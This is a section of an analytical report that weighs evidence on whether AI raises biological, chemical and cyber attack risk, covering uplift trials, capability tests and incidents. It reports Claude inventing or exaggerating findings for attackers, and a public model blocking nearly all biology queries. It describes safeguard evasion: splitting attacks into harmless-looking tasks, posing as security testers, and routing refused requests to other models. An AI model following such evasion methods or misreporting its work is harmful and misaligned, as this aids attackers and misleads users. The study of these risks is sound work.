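Most of the evidence on biological and chemical weapons, which the Code of Practice includes in its category for weapons of mass destruction, comes from experiments in which people answered test questions, wrote plans or did laboratory work with help from a chatbot. The best-documented real attacks happened long before chatbots existed.

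### From intent to release

An attacker needs a reason to attack, knowledge of what to do, materials, a working product and a way to release it. The category is based on the assumption that AI helps with enough of these to make an attack noticeably more likely or more destructive.

| Step | How AI might help | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Probably little | Hardly any |
| Knowledge | Explaining research, answering questions, drafting plans | Test questions and written plans |
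| Materials | Finding suppliers, getting past their checks | A few capability tests |
| Production | Working out why an experiment failed | One large laboratory trial |
| Release | Planning and logistics | Experts' opinions of plans |

A study of one step in making a weapon can't measure a chatbot's total effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of making the agent and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. Multiplying these gives a one in 1,000 chance of success. If a chatbot raises the chance of a workable plan to 60%, the overall chance triples, but only if the other three chances stay the same. People who can't plan without a chatbot may also be worse than average in the laboratory, which would reduce the effect, but the chatbot might help them there too, which would increase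 it.

### The first experiments

Two American organisations ran the best-known early experiments, and both studied written work. In one experiment, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the research institute RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

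OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students completed written tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this a mild uplift at most and said it was too small to be conclusive.

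Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as definitive, because both designs had considerable limitations. Fifteen groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which later worked with OpenAI on laboratory tests, noted that the GPT-4 experiments covered only written tasks. Someone who has never grown a cell may still fail to carry out a good written plan. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

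In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Textbooks often omit this kind of practical knowledge. Virologists answering questions from their own specialities, with the internet but without AI, got 22% right on average. OpenAI's o3 model got 44% right and outscored 94% of the virologists.

Because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The version in that report has 279 questions, but the developers used only the 107 that don't need images, so their model's score isn't comparable with a score on the whole test.

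The result is still strong evidence that models have some of the knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but much weaker evidence about what a novice could do with it. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. The company considered its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, safe enough without these measures but had started preparing them for future models.

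Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of about 25% without the model and 63% with Claude Opus 4, roughly two and a half times as high. With so few people, the true ratio could be quite different, and the trial again measured the quality of written plans.

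Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the company acted without claiming to have shown that the model was dangerous. Because the decision rests on the company's uncertainty, it is weak evidence of danger for regulators to cite in support of the category.

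### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A month after the release, 153 novices started work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Opus 4, had their safety filters switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work.

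The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both a cut of about three quarters in the success rate and an increase to more than two and a half times the rate without models.

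The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, planning for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the large effect the forecasters expected, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

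Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models finished about six days earlier. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight.

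The trial came much closer to real production than any written test, but it was easier in several ways than what an attacker would face. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, did the tasks separately, and never had to release anything. It was harder in other ways, because they had to work alone for four hours a day, couldn't study at home, and faced a deadline.

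### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many biologists have counted on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by practice, as a barrier to novices. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see techniques demonstrated.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation, based on reading the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials for one task, which only 12 of them finished. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12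 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. But the notebooks show that wrong choices on paper caused many failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do today.

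*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants without models managed cell culture, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, but nearly everyone failed the other core tasks.

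*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month as the laboratory trial, used test questions and found very different results. Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and the odds of a right answer were about 4.2 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But on long virology tasks, novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without, which is no clear difference.

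The effect was predictably larger on questions than in the laboratory, because copying a model's correct answer is enough to get full marks, but a person can follow correct instructions and still kill the cells. Regulators therefore can't convert a rise in a model's test scores into a rise in the chance of an attack.

### Current models and expert users

Developers now test whether their models can help experts as well as novices. Anthropic uses two thresholds in its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its model without the public safeguards. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

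Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, but calls this a conservative choice and admits it is hard to be sure. It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. None has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

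The model's mistakes suggest that people with relevant expertise would benefit most from it. It made overoptimistic plans, guessed some figures and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew enough to challenge it usually caught these errors, while others carried them forward. In June, Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

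Another test had a harmless goal. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are far too few for a precise comparison, and nobody carried out the plans.

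*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't crossed the higher threshold, but criticises the company for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking an outside organisation to check the biological and chemical findings. The reviewers also estimate that people in one of the automated comparisons had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look less capable than it was.

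OpenAI has reached a similar position. Notebookcheck reported that the company rated GPT-6 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below the top. The rating is less reassuring than the site made it sound, because OpenAI's framework reserves "High" for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

### Scientists who hid their use of Claude

Until September 2026, the public evidence of biological misuse came mostly from research settings, Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) then described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. The scientists had evaded the company's regional restrictions, and some had hidden what they were working on.

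Claude helped some researchers more than others. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. A bird flu researcher could use only weaker models, which gave mainly clerical help, according to Anthropic. In another case, Claude drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Two other researchers worked on toxins, and the filters largely did not interfere.

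These cases are evidence that scientists with the training and facilities for dangerous work want to use American models and will evade controls to get them, but they aren't evidence of a weapons plot. Anthropic did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who had seen the findings in advance, called the researchers "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes well beyond what the company had established. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

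The cases also show a limit of safeguards. The first group used a service whose operators regained access within days of a ban and built a system that used more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. Strict safeguards at one company may do little if another company's model will answer.

### Past attacks

Non-state groups have seldom tried to kill large numbers of people with germs or poison, and germs have usually disappointed them.

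| Attack | Type | Casualties | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee cult, Oregon, 1984 | Bacteria | 751 ill, no deaths | A medical laboratory |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, early 1990s | Bacteria and toxin | None known | Trained scientists, large funds |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1994 and 1995 | Nerve agent | More than 20 deaths, thousands injured | Trained scientists, large funds |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Bacteria | 5 deaths, 17 others ill | Access to a specialist laboratory, according to the FBI |

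*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how the Rajneeshees contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. The FBI concluded that a US Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters, but he died before facing charges.

Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and scientists, but its biological attacks still failed. This may suggest that a chatbot's advice wouldn't make much difference, because knowledge was only one of many obstacles. But the cult's scientists also made basic mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was an expert who already had more skill and better access to materials than a chatbot could provide.

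The record can't show whether chatbots have made attacks more likely. The table lists two biological attacks that caused casualties in about 40 years, or one every 20 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such attacks in four years of mass chatbot use is 82%. If chatbots had doubled the rate, the chance would be 67%, so four years without an attack would be only weak evidence against a doubling. A tenfold increase would be easier to detect, since the chance would then be only 14%. These estimates are rough because the underlying rate has probably changed since 1984.

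### Chemicals and explosives

Chemical weapons and explosives don't spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver. This makes a death toll in the millions far less plausible than for a contagious pathogen. But explosives have a much longer record of criminal use, and two official investigations in the United States have linked chatbots to bombings.

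On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, and shot himself. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related laws. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. In May 2025 a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. Federal prosecutors said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives and that another man had sent him much of the material for the bomb.

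In both cases, the chatbot apparently contributed information at the knowledge stage. Nobody has established that either man would have failed without it, since bomb instructions circulated online long before chatbots. The cases show that attackers do use chatbots, but they are much weaker evidence of marginal risk. Explosives aren't among the weapons the Code of Practice lists, but Anthropic still added new filters for high-yield explosives in 2026.

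James Gates of Charlotte, North Carolina, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. Even if it is true, an attempt to poison one person is very different from a chemical weapon attack with many victims.

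There is less experimental evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Only three chemistry experts scored Mythos 5.1. Two compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so an average of their scores would be meaningless.

*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system that normally avoids toxic molecules. The system generated 40,000 toxic ones in six hours. The molecules existed only as computer designs. Making them would have required a chemist, ingredients and equipment, and known nerve agents were already deadly enough for an attacker's purposes. Because the system was a specialised design tool, the EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover it.

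### Whether the category is premature

Critics of the category can point out that no recorded biological or chemical attack is known to have depended on AI. In the largest laboratory trial, models didn't increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks. The more alarming results mostly come from written tasks, and much of the evidence about current models comes from the companies that sell them. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

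Precaution also hinders people doing legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, its public model, with almost all biology queries blocked. A student asking about vaccines would lose access to a useful tool because of a risk nobody had measured.

Supporters of the category reply that trials take too long to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2025 and published them in February 2026. The analysis of the models' mistakes followed in November, and by then developers had released several generations of better models. The trial also tested novices, and the experts' ratings and the errors in Mythos 5.1's plans suggest that trained people may gain more. Fewer people are trained, but those who are already have the laboratory skills that most of the novices lacked. US intelligence agencies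 also think that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Their other argument is about severity. Mouton and colleagues cite COVID-19 as an example of the damage even a moderate pandemic can do. If an engineered pandemic would kill a million people, a model that raised its yearly probability by one in 10,000 would add 100 expected deaths a year. An increase of one in a million would add one. Only the first figure would exceed the number of deaths in the chatbot lawsuits described earlier, and none of the experiments can distinguish between these two increases.

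The argument from severity is strong for contagious pathogens and considerably weaker for chemicals, although the Code puts both in one category. The experiments provide better support for requiring developers to test their models than for any particular estimate of the danger. Test scores, written plans and laboratory results differ so much that a developer can't infer one from another, and the evidence on novices is already out of date.

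Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help, but it would need many more participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, and each person would have to do eight weeks of laboratory work.

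## Cyberattacks: from forecast to recorded harm

Biological attacks are rare, but cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can look for the use of AI in real attacks as well as in experiments. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI-assisted hacking in largely hypothetical terms. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2026 edition cites real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

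Regulators who cite cyberattacks to justify a risk category may be claiming that models can carry out attacks in tests, that attackers use models, or that losses have risen as a result. The evidence for the first claim is strong and recent. There is some good evidence for the second, mostly from companies. The third is much harder to establish because it requires knowing what criminals would have stolen without AI.

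### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, one of which is capture-the-flag tasks, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

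The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and "Zero Energy" is AISI's hardest range so far.

| Reported | Model | Range | Runs solved |
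|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

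Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the GPT-5.5 result. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with close scores. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as two successes against six would still occur by chance about one time in six.

The early ranges were also easier to attack than a real company's network. They had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It started with access to the network, which real attackers first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

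AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) partly answers that question. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find, so the models had to discover an unintended one. AISI had to switch off the models' safeguards to measure what they can do, so the results apply to an attacker who has got around them, not to an ordinary customer.

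AI models' cyber capabilities have improved faster than AISI forecast. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours a human expert would need) that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the second rate implied, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI didn't know whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

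### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break in through faulty software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals are entirely above zero, so it is fairly certain that the models were ahead of the trend, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

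The most striking evidence on finding flaws is a count of newly recorded vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after some companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was also giving those companies up to $100 million in free use of its models. Spending that much on looking for flaws will turn up more of them, and an older model might have found many of the same ones. The security start-up AISLE says that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries.

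The software library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The result is hard to generalise from because curl is among the most thoroughly inspected programs in the world. Still, it supports Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved more at judging which ones mattered.

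### A category made by a company

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and didn't put it on general sale. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", meaning that defenders get a dangerous tool before everyone else does.

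This was, in effect, a risk classification. Anthropic decided that a type of model was too dangerous for ordinary release, restricted access to it, and chose who would be exempt. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to assess and reduce the risk of large cyberattacks, but don't prescribe a list of permitted customers. The organisations that Anthropic left out had no legal right to appeal. Two months later, the US government itself restricted the company's models through export controls.

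The evidence at the time of the announcement came largely from the company. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the claims sounded overhyped, partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Restricting access does make independent checks harder, and a reputation for dangerous power can be good for business. Within weeks, AISI, a government body with no product to sell, answered part of the criticism by testing the model and seeing it take over a simulated network.

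A restriction by one company also works only until a competitor catches up. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, comparable to Mythos. The newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger, so the restriction may have given defenders somewhat longer than three weeks. AISI estimated in July 2026 that models anyone can download and modify trailed the best restricted models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

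Some sceptics observed that no catastrophe had followed the release of GPT-5.5. This was evidence against the most extreme predictions but only weak evidence about the restriction, since only a few weeks had passed and many intrusions stay hidden for longer.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of attackers using AI. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

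The attackers chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks, so no single request looked malicious. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. People approved the important steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it and the choice of which data to take.

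Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. These figures show how much labour the attackers saved, but not whether they succeeded more often than a human team would have. The attackers relied mostly on standard security-testing tools.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved.

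Outside experts disputed how much the case proved. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold, speculative claims without verifiable evidence. The researcher Kevin Beaumont similarly complained about the lack of technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else could. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

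The criticism weakens the claim that the attack was a turning point more than the claim that it happened. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and Claude's replies, so it was well placed to know what they had used the model for, but less able to judge who they were or what the victims lost. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, and it ended its account by urging security teams to adopt such tools.

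*사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column in South Korea, describes another case, which Google disclosed in September 2026. In under six hours, an attacker who had got into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a large operation to steal login details. This is again a company's account of its own investigation, but two companies with access to different evidence now report attackers handing whole stages of an operation to AI.

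### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea denied it.

Binance published its findings within a week. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence:

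- **June:** An engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a recruiter for a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that infected his computer.
- **20 October:** The hackers used that computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of two more developers' systems.
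- **29 October:** They used stolen login details to make Binance's own systems approve the transfers.

By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving roughly $3.5 billion missing.

Two people in the industry drew opposite lessons about AI from the Binance hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, concluded that the only new element was the victim's AI. The fake recruiter, infected files and reused passwords were familiar methods, and "none of it required a model", he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

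Segal has a commercial interest, since Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious behaviour in video calls. But the known facts fit Segal's account better than Zhao's. The FBI blamed the same North Korean campaign for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and that theft also began with a developer's compromised computer. These hackers were evidently capable of very large thefts before the 2026 models existed.

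Even if the attack didn't require AI, the hackers may have used it. They could have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages, or software to alter a face on a video call, without leaving any trace at Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, was more cautious than Zhao and warned only that AI would soon "turbocharge" such crimes.

If Segal is right, the theft doesn't fit well in a category focused on offensive AI. Annex III doesn't list internal assistants for engineers, so the Act's security requirements for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to one. It does cover AI safety components of critical infrastructure, and several respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation wanted it to cover other AI systems that keep infrastructure running. The Commission decided to monitor the subject. Even with that broader coverage, a cryptocurrency exchange's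 assistant probably wouldn't have qualified, but a similar assistant at a power company might have.

### How AI enters the loss figures

A total for "AI-related losses" could easily mislead. Because the OECD also counts indirect harm, the Binance theft alone could add $6.3 billion to the total, even if the hackers would have reached the same computers another way.

Earlier crypto thefts show that attributing an attack to AI often rests on inference. In April 2026 hackers stole almost $600 million in two attacks. An investigator at TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Miami Herald that AI had very likely helped, because the attacks were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Four days after the Binance theft, AI was again thought likely to have helped because the exchange was so well defended, though nobody had confirmed its use. The next day, Binance described mostly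 old methods. Sophistication can also come from patience, money and skilled people, all of which state-backed groups have.

Incident databases can then record such inferences as data. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, names a $285 million theft from the trading platform Drift, probably one of the two April attacks. According to the entry, cheaper, easier hacking with AI had "directly resulted" in large losses. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) attributes a $4.7 million theft to hackers who used AI, based on an article about AI's growing ability to exploit old code. Either entry may be right, but an analyst who added up such entries would be treating journalists' explanations as measurements.

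Overall losses vary so much from year to year that even a large effect of AI would be hard to see in them. The research company Chainalysis put cryptocurrency theft at nearly $4 billion in 2022, about $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. Losses fell and then rose, while AI models improved throughout. A single theft can also dominate a year's total, as the Bybit theft did in 2025 and the Binance theft has in 2026.

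IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covered 600 breached organisations, found that attackers had used AI in 16% of breaches, mostly for deceptive messages and impersonation. But the average cost of a breach fell that year, from $4.88 million to $4.44 million. To establish whether attackers' use of AI caused extra losses, researchers would need to know how many of those breaches would have failed without it.

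The same gap affects official and insurance data. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI includes much consumer fraud and depends on what victims noticed. Insurers record losses more reliably because they check claims before paying, but those checks don't necessarily reveal which tools the criminal used.

### A model of expected losses

Another approach is to estimate AI's effect on each part of an attack and calculate the result from those estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

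Their basic formula is:

Expected annual loss = N × A × P × D

Here N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. An attack usually fails if any necessary step fails, so P is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given success at the step before.

An invented example shows how small improvements add up:

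| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | €100,000 | €110,000 |
| Expected annual loss | €10 million | €22 million |

No single factor rises by more than 40%, but the expected loss more than doubles because the factors are multiplied together. Errors multiply too, so if each of the four figures with AI could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the true expected loss could be anywhere from about €4 million to €112 million, and AI might even have reduced the loss.

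Murray and colleagues worked in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, preferring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to affect.
2. They broke each scenario into the four factors, and divided the attack itself into steps using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.
3. They estimated the risk without AI from police, government and industry data, mostly from the previous two to three years, and had a specialist review each estimate.
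4. They chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent how capable an AI system is.
5. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They drew random values from the experts' ranges many times over, which produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single number.

The fifth step is the weakest. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part, and they estimated only one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals use ransomware to lock or steal small companies' data and demand payment. The researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts for all nine scenarios. In the shared scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the imaginary experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. One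 human expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

In the model, the AI of autumn 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. Expected losses fell for ransomware against large companies and for elite state espionage. Murray and colleagues think these decreases are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the original data, and cutting off extreme values lowers the average. Another explanation, which appeared in the simulated experts' reasoning, is that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Claude invented findings during the 2025 campaign, which gives this explanation some support.

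The underlying data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The estimates with AI are also too high because the calculation assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and has bypassed its safeguards. The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The researchers ran their final simulations in October 2025 and treated a model that could solve all of Cybench as a future case, but according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially reached that level by April 2026.

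Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but a regulator can still use the method to see where experts disagree. The experts' estimates were much closer on the chance that a step in an attack succeeds than on how many criminals would start attacking or how much damage they would do. More capability tests won't resolve those disagreements, which are about people's behaviour.

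### What defenders gain

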